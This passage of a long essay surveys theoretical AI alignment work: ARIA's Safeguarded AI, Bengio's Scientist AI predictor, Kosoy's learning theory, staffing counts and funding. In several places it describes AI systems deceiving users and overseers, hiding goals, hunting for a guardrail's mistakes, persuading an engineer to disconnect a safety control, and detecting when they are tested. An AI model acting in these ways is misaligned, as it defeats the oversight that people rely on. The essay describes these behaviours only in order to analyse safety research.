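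ARC's programme comes closer to what pessimists ask for. Its estimates wouldn't depend on an AI's good behaviour in tests, and they could in principle reveal a plan that the AI had never carried out. But they would still depend on someone's definition of a catastrophe, so the goal specification problem remains, although recognizing a catastrophe may be easier than stating everything people want. Winer calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC also makes no promises about later systems. The 2026 reply to Matolcsi grants that an aligned AI might fail to align the AI it builds next.

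Someone who shares the pessimists' view of the danger could value this work more than its leaders do. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent, and sees ARC as a backup for that case. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. A reader who is nearly certain that existing methods will break down would consider the backup about four times as likely to be needed than Christiano does.

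## Systems designed to be provably safe

ARC and Resolution work with neural networks much as companies build them now, and look for better grounds to trust them. Other researchers would rather change the design. One proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would put a proof checker between an AI and the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, wants to train a system that predicts events but has no goals. Vanessa Kosoy is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, which she hopes builders can eventually use to prove that an agent will do what people want.

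### A checker between the AI and the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect everything relevant to safety. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model, either a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

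Suppose an AI controls the drain of a reservoir that holds 100 units of water. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. In the world model, rain adds anything from 0 to 10 units an hour, with no probabilities attached, and the drain can remove up to 20. Every hour, a checker takes the current level, adds 10 and subtracts what the AI proposes to drain. It allows the proposal if the result is at most 100, and otherwise opens the drain fully. If the level is within the limit now, it will be within it an hour later and, by the same argument, every hour after that.

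The proof would hold even if the AI were a neural network that nobody understands, or even one trying to cause a flood, because the proof depends only on the checker, the drain and the rain. This should appeal to pessimists, who doubt that anyone can find out what goals a trained network has.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

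### Whether the hard problem has only moved

The reservoir is an easy case because a flood is easy to define and rain is easy to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a much harder one, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a way to read its beliefs, which is the problem of the diamond in the vault. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A sceptic can fairly object that writing the specification and the world model already requires solving goal specification and ontology identification, and that the proof covers only the rest.

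Part of the reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, a plan with a proof of safety has at least a 98 percent chance of being safe for a week, and at least a 42 percent chance for a year. The model can also list everything a person might do, as the reservoir model does with rain, instead of predicting people in detail. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe in every case.

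Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down.

The last point is the most convincing. A reservoir's owners can look up whether it has ever rained more than 10 units in an hour, but not the assumptions built into a neural network. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because an accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form people can't read. The calculation about hours of safety works only if the error rate holds for the plans the AI proposes, and an AI trying to cause a flood would look for the hour when the model is wrong.

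A safety specification has one advantage over the goals that ruined the hospital's waiting list, because Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system can satisfy it completely. A shorter waiting list always scores better, but draining the reservoir further gains nothing once it is below its limit.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, led by Dalrymple. The programme planned to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train AI to use them, and test the results in areas such as energy and supply chains. Dalrymple hoped that if the trials succeeded, governments and companies might agree to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024). By April 2025, nine teams were working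 on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

That summer ARIA advertised for a single team to lead the machine learning work, with a budget of £18 million. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen nobody, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

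ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though it let the existing ones finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to a hypothesis that ARIA now considers false, that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. Because of that hypothesis, the programme had meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service.

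In spring 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser after almost three years as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change as part of its usual practice of fixed terms. His successor, Nora Ammann, had helped run the programme from the start. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan published that May, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

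ARIA is funding eight projects on secure software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents, and another is to protect code on millions of Android phones. Dalrymple had suggested a firewall with a proof of correctness for power grids and water systems that now send their commands over the internet. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military programme in which software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Writing such proofs for large systems took enormous effort, but Ammann hopes AI agents can do most of the work.

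People don't have to trust the agents for this to work. For example, an agent might search for a quantity that never rises while a power grid is running and that would have to rise before the grid failed. Finding one may be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it far more easily. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. This is close to the sceptic's objection, and part of the programme aims to help people write and audit specifications.

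The new plan is more likely to produce something useful by 2027, but it addresses less of the pessimists' problem. Secure software would make it harder for an AI to break out of a test or into a power station, which the hacking incidents of 2026 showed is necessary, but it wouldn't determine what the AI tries to do. The plan also partly depends on alignment, though the programme was meant to make society less dependent on it. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

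The gatekeeper would also have addressed one of the core problems on Dalrymple's 2023 list, which is that any plan good enough to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to check. Few others work on this problem, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety found no research agenda aimed at it in 2025. A proof checker could help because it can check a proof far longer than any person could read.

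Dalrymple's lower estimate of the risk from AI reflects a change in how he sees language models. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), he says he once saw AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic skill can develop without moral skill. He now thinks the most efficient way to acquire strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, including the concept of good, and making them more coherent. He says this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". Gabriel Alfour answered that models contradict themselves on moral questions, depending on the prompt's wording, and regularly try to deceive him.

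Dalrymple agreed that language models often deceive their users. He also admitted that conversations with them had restored his confidence, and that he would have found this very suspicious in 2024. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he told Vals that he still considers the remaining risk unacceptable. ARIA doesn't mention his change of mind among its reasons for redirecting the programme.

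### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, wants to build Scientist AI, a predictor that has no reason to lie. A company could ask it whether a plan would hurt anyone before carrying the plan out, whereas an AI with goals of its own might lie to get the plan approved.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to the way companies train AI. A system that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Training it to win approval then rewards it for influencing whoever rates its answers.

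Their design starts by changing the predictor's training data, in which only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. If an engineer writes that a dam is safe, the data records that this engineer made this claim on this date. The predictor is also trained to assign a probability to "the dam is safe" as one possible explanation of why the engineer wrote it.

Suppose 5 percent of dams are unsafe. Engineers call 99 percent of the safe ones safe, but under pressure from the owners they also call 60 percent of the unsafe ones safe. By Bayes' rule, a dam with a favourable report still has a 3.1 percent chance of being unsafe:

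(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.031

A system that imitated engineers would usually write "safe", while the predictor should answer 3.1 percent. In the vault example's terms, Bengio hopes this training will produce the direct translator instead of the human simulator.

The other change is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers are not allowed to choose between versions based on how each version's answers affected the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance.

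The finished predictor could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of a particular harm if the agent goes ahead and if it doesn't. Suppose these are 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent. The action makes the odds of harm about five times higher, so a guardrail set to block anything that more than doubles the odds would stop it. By itself, this rule would allow an action that raised the probability from 10 to 15 percent, so designers would have to set the limits for each kind of harm carefully.

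Much of this is still a design. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for converting raw text into records of who claimed what, but have no finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

### Whether a predictor can turn into an agent

Even an honest forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. A published forecast that a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing might start a run on the bank and come true, while a forecast of 2 percent might keep customers calm and also come true. If developers rewarded accuracy after publication, they might end up with a predictor that steers events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Consequence-invariance removes that reward, but something still has to choose between the two accurate forecasts.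 Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate code, whose rules people can inspect.

Training might also produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the chance of this is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that could be dangerous among randomly initialized predictors with the same training score, whatever that score is. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Nobody knows either number for a large network, though Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small.

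Bengio and his colleagues argue that causing a great disaster would require many coordinated errors, because their predictor would have to underestimate harm on question after question. If a plot needed twenty independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all twenty would be one in 10²⁰. But a single rule inside the network, such as "understate the danger of anything that gives this system more influence", could produce all twenty. Training GPT-4o narrowly on insecure code changed its behaviour on many other subjects. Bengio could answer that GPT-4o had learned to imitate people, including malicious ones, whereas his predictor is meant not to imitate people.

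The predictor also has to support its harder estimates with statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability. A hidden plot would then have to distort statements that people can read, and training would penalize the resulting inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't put into words, so they don't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

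Users could also deliberately turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which of a thousand plans would make the most money and carrying out that plan. The whole system would then pursue profit, even though the predictor has no goals. The safety case doesn't cover such systems or deliberate misuse. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), they are a subject of its current research. The guardrail would have to stop an agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes. If it misses one harmful plan in a thousand, about ten of every 10,000 harmful plans the agent proposes will get through.

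### Learning in a world too big to model

Kosoy studies agents directly. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she tries to work out what can be proved about an agent that has to learn how its world works. The usual kind of result is a regret bound, a proved limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Suppose the total loss after T decisions is at most √T points. After 100 decisions, the agent has lost at most 10 points, or 0.1 per decision. After a million, it has lost at most 1,000, or 0.001 per decision, so on average it does almost as well as the best policy.

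Most such bounds require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism tries to relax this condition by letting a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. The reservoir model, for example, sets limits on the rain without giving any probabilities. Real weather is far too complicated for the agent to model exactly, but the hypothesis is still true if the rain stays within the limits.

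An agent with such a hypothesis judges each action by the worst result the hypothesis allows. Suppose it has two candidate models of the world and must choose between two actions:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 4 | 5 | 4 |

An ordinary Bayesian who thinks the models equally likely expects 5 from A and 4.5 from B, and chooses A. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the models, so it compares worst cases and chooses B, which yields at least 4.

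It can be less cautious if it has more information. If it can establish that the probability of model 1 is between 40 and 60 percent, A is worth at least 4 and B at least 4.4, so it still chooses B. If the range is 45 to 60 percent, A is worth at least 4.5 and it switches to A.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends regret bounds to hypotheses that allow, for each decision, a whole set of probability distributions over what happens next. The actual distribution can be any member of that set each time, and can depend on what the agent has done before. The paper's upper and lower bounds don't meet, so they don't always determine exactly how fast an agent can learn. But they are good enough to identify the problems in which regret over T decisions grows as a power of T smaller than 1, which means that the average regret per decision shrinks towards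 zero. The exact power matters in practice. After a million decisions, a regret of √T averages 0.001 per decision, while a regret of T^0.8 averages about 0.063.

Appel and Kosoy improve on the best earlier bounds in two special cases. One is a repeated choice between options whose average payoffs follow a linear formula, and the other is reinforcement learning with a limited number of situations and actions. They don't address how much computation their methods need, so an agent that meets these bounds might run far too slowly to be practical.

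The standard of success is also modest, because regret here is measured against the best result the agent could guarantee, whatever nature did. If the agent's hypothesis allows both models in the table, an agent that always chooses B has no regret, even if A would have yielded 10 every time. Regret bounds also usually require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Losing 1,000 points in a million decisions may be fine for a delivery robot, but one catastrophic experiment could leave nobody alive to benefit from what the agent learned.

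### How much is left to solve

The proof about the reservoir would still hold after a sharp left turn as long as the world model covered everything the AI could do. A much more capable AI might persuade an engineer to disconnect the drain, and the model would have to include that possibility. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most useful to pessimists when the AI has few ways to affect the world, and least useful when it runs a company or a country.

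Scientist AI tries to address more of the problems that pessimists consider central. It is meant to prevent unwanted goals from forming, and to let people ask about harm in ordinary language without defining it mathematically. But it relies on more untested assumptions. It assumes that the predictor will use "harm" as people do, even in situations no person has understood, and that dangerous predictors are as rare as Bengio expects.

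Kosoy's research most directly addresses a difficulty that MIRI emphasized, that an agent is always smaller than the world it tries to understand. But a regret bound only guarantees that the agent will learn to pursue the reward it is given well, which is dangerous if that reward is wrong.

Researchers could combine the three approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using Bengio's methods to learn a world model from data. They also cite Kosoy's work as one way to include people in the model without predicting exactly what they will do. Someone would still have to write the specification, and for a system more capable than its designers, the specification would have to rule out harms they hadn't thought of.

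## How many people work on each problem

About three people work on Kosoy's theory of learning agents. This estimate comes from Arb Research's 2025 review, which covers about 70 research agendas and estimates how many people work on most of them. The review counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their working week on a subject count as one. The table groups the relevant agendas by problem, with theory in the middle column and experimental or applied research on related questions in the right column.

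| Problem | Theory (FTEs) | Related research (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals and keeping systems correctable | corrigibility, two agendas: 1–10 each | reinforcement learning safety: 20–70; mild optimization: 10–50 |
| Matching an AI's concepts to human ones | natural abstractions: 1–10 | extracting latent knowledge: 20–40; causal abstractions: 10–30 |
| Keeping alignment as capability rises | tiling agents: 1–10 | learning dynamics: 10–50; emergent misalignment: 10–50; brain-like AI: 1–5 |
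| Proving guarantees | asymptotic guarantees: 5–10; heuristic explanations: 1–10; learning-theoretic agenda: 3 | guaranteed safe AI: 10–100; Scientist AI: 1–10 |
| Several of these | high-actuation spaces: 1–10; agent foundations: no figure | |
| Total | 14–73 | 92–405 |

Researchers on mild optimization want an AI to aim for a good enough result instead of the highest possible score. A hospital scheduler built this way would stop once the waiting list was short enough, so it would have less reason to ask for extra forms. Members of the High-actuation spaces project are looking for a way to infer an AI's goals that doesn't depend on the kind of computation it runs on. Their work is meant for a future in which AI runs on a different kind of computation and today's tools for looking inside networks stop working.

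The highest estimate for all the theory work combined is 73 FTEs. Arb Research estimates 100 to 200 for reverse engineering alone, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. It estimates that more than 500 are "in some sense" on the company teams that do post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training. Adding a figure for agent foundations probably wouldn't close the gap, because the review names only eight people there, and two of them, Demski and Eisenstat, also appear under other theory agendas.

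### A more generous count

The reviewers also guessed which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The website of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 29 agendas under goal misgeneralization, more than under any other problem. They include about half of the 24 agendas listed under the difficulty of specifying human values. The estimates for the 29 add up to at least 577 FTEs, even without agent foundations. Someone who believes the work continues under other names could cite this total as proof that hundreds of people are working on one of the pessimists' main problems.

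The label is loose, though. It covers red-teaming, which means attacking a model to see how it fails and accounts for at least 100 of the 577. A red team that moved the coin in the video game would find that the agent still runs to the old place. Developers need to know that, but it doesn't explain why training produced the wrong goal or how to produce the right one. The total also includes 50 to 150 FTEs working on how to train models with examples written by other models.

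Few people work on corrigibility by either count. The six agendas with that label, again excluding agent foundations, have 13 to 45 FTEs in total. One of them is about fitting AI into existing human practices and institutions, and another is about whether people should try to align institutions and cultures instead. Only two are mainly about corrigibility, and they have 2 to 20 FTEs between them. Three of the papers listed under those two are about cryptography and hidden backdoors in models, and their authors may not think of themselves as working on corrigibility.

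Another label, which records how difficult each agenda assumes alignment will be, gives stronger support for the generous count. At least fourteen agendas are meant to help in the worst case, where AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive their overseers without practice. Thirteen of these have staffing estimates, which total 229–675 FTEs. They include reverse engineering, methods for reading a model's hidden knowledge, and AI control, which is research on safely getting useful work out of a model that may be plotting against its users. So hundreds of people may be doing research meant for a world roughly as dangerous as the one pessimists describe.

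Much of that research aims to detect or contain dangerous systems. Detection gives people more time, but that helps only if somebody can then build a safe system, and Soares would add that the detector may stop working when the system's abilities suddenly increase. Someone who expects gradual progress has less reason to leave these researchers out of the count and can fairly include most of them.

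### How reliable the estimates are

The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects, but they asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts those researchers knew best. The ranges are also wide, so "1–10" could mean one doctoral student or a well-staffed group.

When someone has checked a small entry, the number was near the bottom of that range. For the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Altair asked the reviewers to list his group, Dovetail, at 2 FTEs, averaged over the year. The entry named five people, so counting names can more than double the estimate. If the six theory agendas in the table with a range of 1–10 each had 2 FTEs, the theory total would be 20 to 25.

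Adding entries together also counts some people more than once. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell appear under both corrigibility and natural abstractions, and Skalse appears under reinforcement learning safety, assistance games and guaranteed safe AI. FTE estimates should in principle divide each person's time between subjects, but two hours is too short to find out how dozens of researchers divide theirs. Two entries on interpretability have the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs and the same ten names, including Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers, so somebody probably copied one from the other.

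The review also had worse mistakes. A reader who evidently worked at AE Studio, which has its own entry, pointed out that the titles of the company's three listed outputs were invented, though the links led to real work. A listed critique didn't exist, and its web address looked like a placeholder written by a language model. The reviewers have since corrected the titles. They say they wrote the review themselves and used language models for narrow tasks such as filtering links and formatting. At least one similar error remains. The review credits a paper on inoculation prompting to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one place and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. These errors don't directly involve headcounts, but the review gives no source for most of its headcounts, so they are harder to check than titles.

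Other errors make the count too low. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* says that the review used only public information and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. This seriously limits its coverage of agent foundations, where people may spend years trying to say what the problem is. The reviewers looked for academic papers by searching titles and abstracts for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and by going through the output of about 120 safety researchers. They could easily have missed a complexity theorist whose results matter for debate but who never mentions AI safety.

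The 2024 edition is a useful check because the same kind of error should recur each year. Its reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry. They also gave the learning-theoretic agenda 3 FTEs, but put guaranteed safe AI at 10 to 50 and post-training at more than 1,000. The companies are unlikely to have lost half their post-training staff in a year when they were expanding, so the lower figure for 2025 probably reflects a different guess about who counts. The comparable theory entries total 13.5 to 85.5 FTEs in 2024 and 14 to 73 in 2025. The categories changed too much for a precise comparison, but these figures show no sign of a surge into theory after MIRI closed its team.

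A separate count from September 2025 grouped staff by organization instead of by agenda. Its author found organizations with an AI search tool, estimated their staff from their websites, and put all of technical AI safety at about 620 FTEs. Three active organizations in agent foundations had 8 FTEs in total: 5 at Dovetail, 2 at CORAL (Kosoy's group), and 1 at Orthogonal. MIRI's row listed 10 FTEs but was marked as closed in 2024 and left out of the total. By these figures, the closure removed more than half of the FTEs at organizations devoted to the subject. Demski and Eisenstat kept working, but a count of organizations easily misses people funded by individual grants.

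This count has faults too. It includes the research group Apart twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. An academic researcher objected that it measures the staff of organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses a lot of university research. It also lists 85 FTEs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, while Arb Research counts more than 500 people in post-training alone. Most of that difference depends on whether training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as alignment research.

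Both methods still give at most dozens of people working on theory. For theory to rival reverse engineering, that count would have to be several times too low, without a similar undercount of reverse engineering. This could be the case if many university mathematicians are doing relevant work that nobody has recognized. Otherwise, the size of the imbalance is much better established than any single number in the table.

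### What changed in 2026

Arb Research's data stop in November 2025, before Resolution opened. Adding Resolution's staff of nearly 30 to the table would count many people twice. Irving and Pfau, for example, are already in it under asymptotic guarantees. All five members of the new agent foundations team were already in the field. Gillen is the only person the review names in one of its two corrigibility entries, and he might even spend less time on that agenda after his move.

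So far, Resolution has mostly given secure full-time work to people who were already doing the research. This can raise the number of FTEs without adding anyone, because a researcher who spends a third of the year on grant applications contributes only two thirds of an FTE. Larger growth depends on Resolution's plan to reach 40 to 80 staff within two years. If it hires from outside the field, it could have as many people as the table lists for all theory work, although some of them would do experiments. The total will hardly change if it hires from ARC, Dovetail and the universities.

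### How many would be enough

Soares's rough figures from 2022 imply that 300 to 600 person-years of research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's remain. That would take 73 people about four to eight years, or 14 people about 21 to 43 years. Both estimates are optimistic, because they assume that everyone in the theory column does this kind of research and that the work divides evenly.

Soares also thought that two hundred people spread over a hundred unrelated approaches might put the odds in humanity's favour. The table has nine theoretical agendas, some of them closely related. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that the whole field is growing by around 20 percent a year. At that rate, theory would reach two hundred people in five or six years if it started with 73, and in nearly fifteen if it started with 14. By this standard, the staffing is clearly inadequate for anyone who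 expects very capable AI within a decade. Someone who thinks experiments will be enough can accept the same numbers and see no shortage.

Another standard is theory's share of the field, which is between 0.4 and 4 percent of the FTEs in Arb Research's review, depending on which ends of the ranges are right and taking open-ended figures at their minimum. That looks low beside Christiano's estimate of a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, though a 25 percent chance of needing theory doesn't mean that a quarter of researchers should work on it. It is more useful to compare what one more person would add in each area. The fifteenth theorist probably adds more than the five-hundredth post-training researcher if theorists can make progress in the time available, but very little if they can't. MIRI's leaders came to believe that they can't.

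The share can also mislead. If companies hired another 500 people for post-training, theory's share would fall sharply even if no theorists left. The share is more useful for measuring where new people go. A field of 620 people that grows by a fifth in a year gains about 125. If 2 percent of them chose theory, theory would gain two or three people.

A third concern is that some agendas depend on very few people. The review lists only Demski under tiling agents, only Byrnes under brain-like AI, and three people under the learning-theoretic agenda. If each researcher had a 10 percent chance every year of leaving the subject for good, an agenda with one person would have a 59 percent chance of still existing after five years. With three people, any of whom could continue alone, the chance would be 93 percent. An agenda doesn't get that protection if its three people work on separate projects,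 or if two of them are assistants who can't work without the founder.

The 2024 edition listed two researchers under question-answer counterfactual intervals, a plan in which an AI would work out its own goal from a formal description of how a person would answer questions. The plan has no entry in 2025, and the reviewers don't explain why. They may have removed the entry while reorganizing, since they changed many categories, but a subject can also disappear easily when only two people work on it. Theory looks weakest by the number of people on each problem. Hiring is also a cheaper remedy for this than for the total amount of work, since adding a second capable person to each of six agendas would cost six salaries.

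The supply of trained newcomers may matter more than the current headcount. Dovetail's fellowship is the most visible route into agent foundations. Five of the eight people named under that subject in 2025 were the five listed for Dovetail the year before, including Altair. MATS and AI Safety Camp offer other routes, but mentors are scarce, and the time established theorists spend teaching comes out of a very small amount of research time. Resolution, the employer with the most money for the subject, wants experienced people first.

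Universities produce theorists, such as Skalse, Thornley and Neth, without using any of that time. People with academic training still have to learn what the alignment problem is, which can take months when the ideas are mainly in someone's head, as Wentworth's new colleague found. They need much less time when someone has written down a precise question. ARC published its no-coincidence conjecture in 2025, and by the end of November Arb Research had listed a paper on it by John Dunbar and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. Arb did not name either of them among the people working on ARC's agenda.

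## Who pays, and for how long

Arb Research names no funder for seven of the nine theoretical agendas counted above: agent foundations, tiling agents, natural abstractions, heuristic explanations, high-actuation spaces and the two on corrigibility. The other two both aim at guarantees: asymptotic guarantees, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, funded by UK AISI, ARIA, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Bengio's Scientist AI has six funders, including ARIA, the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.

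Work with a blank funding line can still have funders. SFF recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's research in 2025, and UK AISI supported Wu and colleagues' work at ARC. The reviewers also left the line blank for an interpretability entry with 30 to 60 FTEs, so they may not have looked for every funder. But Demski and AFFINE found that money for agent foundations was short after MIRI closed its team.

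### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. That was a large sum for the field. In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the news site estimated that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had paid for about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight the year before. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

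By the time UK AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and 60 projects won grants averaging about £450,000.

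The programme was unusually open to theory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community "currently underrates". The eleven areas include cryptography, computational complexity, game theory and learning theory, as well as applied subjects such as AI control, but not agent foundations. Many of the suggested questions are about debate and other ways of overseeing AI. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says some areas have more detail largely because the institute and its collaborators had worked on them.

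Some of MIRI's old subject still qualifies for funding if an applicant can state it precisely enough. In one question on its learning theory list, UK AISI cites Kosoy and asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models. No computer can run AIXI, so UK AISI wants a narrower language of hypotheses that still favours simple ones, in which the time needed to find the best plan grows only polynomially with hypothesis length. Doubling the length n from 20 to 40 makes a calculation of n² steps four times as long, but one of 2ⁿ steps about a million times as long. An answer would help fill a gap in Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, which don't account for computing time.

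The grants that recipients and UK AISI have described fund several kinds of work. LawZero received one for Scientist AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict which of several solutions a network will learn. Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users, and whether designers should make it forget some of what it learns. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen has two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study how models detect that someone is testing them.

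The Stanford and Tübingen projects both bear on whether good behaviour in training will last, though neither team describes its work in MIRI's terms. They support the view that research on the four problems continues under other names. But UK AISI hasn't committed to paying for this research for long. It had promised another funding round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

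### Why theory fits grants badly

Funders like to see progress while a project is under way. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, a separate scheme with grants of up to £200,000, normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, and according to UK AISI's *Grants*, each payment depends on reports about agreed milestones. An experimenter can promise a dataset by March and results by June. ARC can sometimes set milestones too, because it can measure how much more accurate its estimates are than sampling. A discovery about what it means for an agent to trust its successor is harder to schedule. Demski's group might spend a year finding out that its best definition is wrong, which could be useful progress but would look to a funder like a missed deadline.

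Grants are also short compared with the work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects and only 4 to 6 months for those that UK AISI funds directly, though neither range is a strict limit. Suppose a theorist is funded by two-year grants and has a 70 percent chance of renewing each one. She would need four renewals to work for ten years, and her chance of getting all four is 24 percent. With one-year grants she would need nine, and her chance would fall to 4 percent. A theorist who knows these odds will tend to choose questions she can answer before her next application.

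Independent researchers also could not apply to the Alignment Project on their own. Applicants had to be affiliated with a university, research body, nonprofit or suitable company, so a former MIRI researcher working alone would first have needed a host. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid for small projects related to AI safety, made grants to individuals. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, writes in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that some grants, including those to individuals, could be legally complex for the charity that housed it.

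Parikh also thinks grantmakers rarely know a subject deeply unless they have years of experience in it, which makes it hard for them to become convinced of promising ideas that others overlook or consider "low status". He was writing about grantmaking in general, but agent foundations is a good example. A grantmaker can't evaluate the work by counting users or running code, and few outsiders can judge whether a new definition is better than the old one.

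Some theorists make this harder by refusing to give funders the explanations they want. A commenter on MIRI's late 2025 appeal asked for a list of the institute's outputs and the budget for each. Sabien replied that MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who want a specific, known product should give it less money. The answer is candid, but donors who accept it have to rely on their opinion of the people involved.

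### Whether the judgement was fair

The commenter objected that other charities change direction often and still tell donors which projects succeeded, which failed and what they cost. A funder who asked the same questions about agent foundations in 2024 would have found discouraging answers. MIRI's leaders, who knew the work better than almost anyone, had lost hope in it, and even Demski doesn't expect practical results soon. A funder who understood the work could decide on this evidence to spend the money elsewhere.

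The decision is harder to defend for a fund that expects most of its grants to fail. If a major advance in alignment theory is worth $20 million to a funder, a $50,000 grant is worth making when it has more than a 0.25 percent chance of producing one. Nobody can say whether the chance for a typical agent foundations project is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and past results don't help much, because fewer than ten people did this work at a time. MIRI also complained that the work was too slow. A funder who expects AGI later than MIRI does, or who thinks governments might delay it, could agree with MIRI about the pace and still fund the work.

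The low funding therefore probably has at least two causes. Funders had fair reasons for doubt, and their procedures would have made good work of this kind hard to recognize if it existed.

### What MIRI could afford

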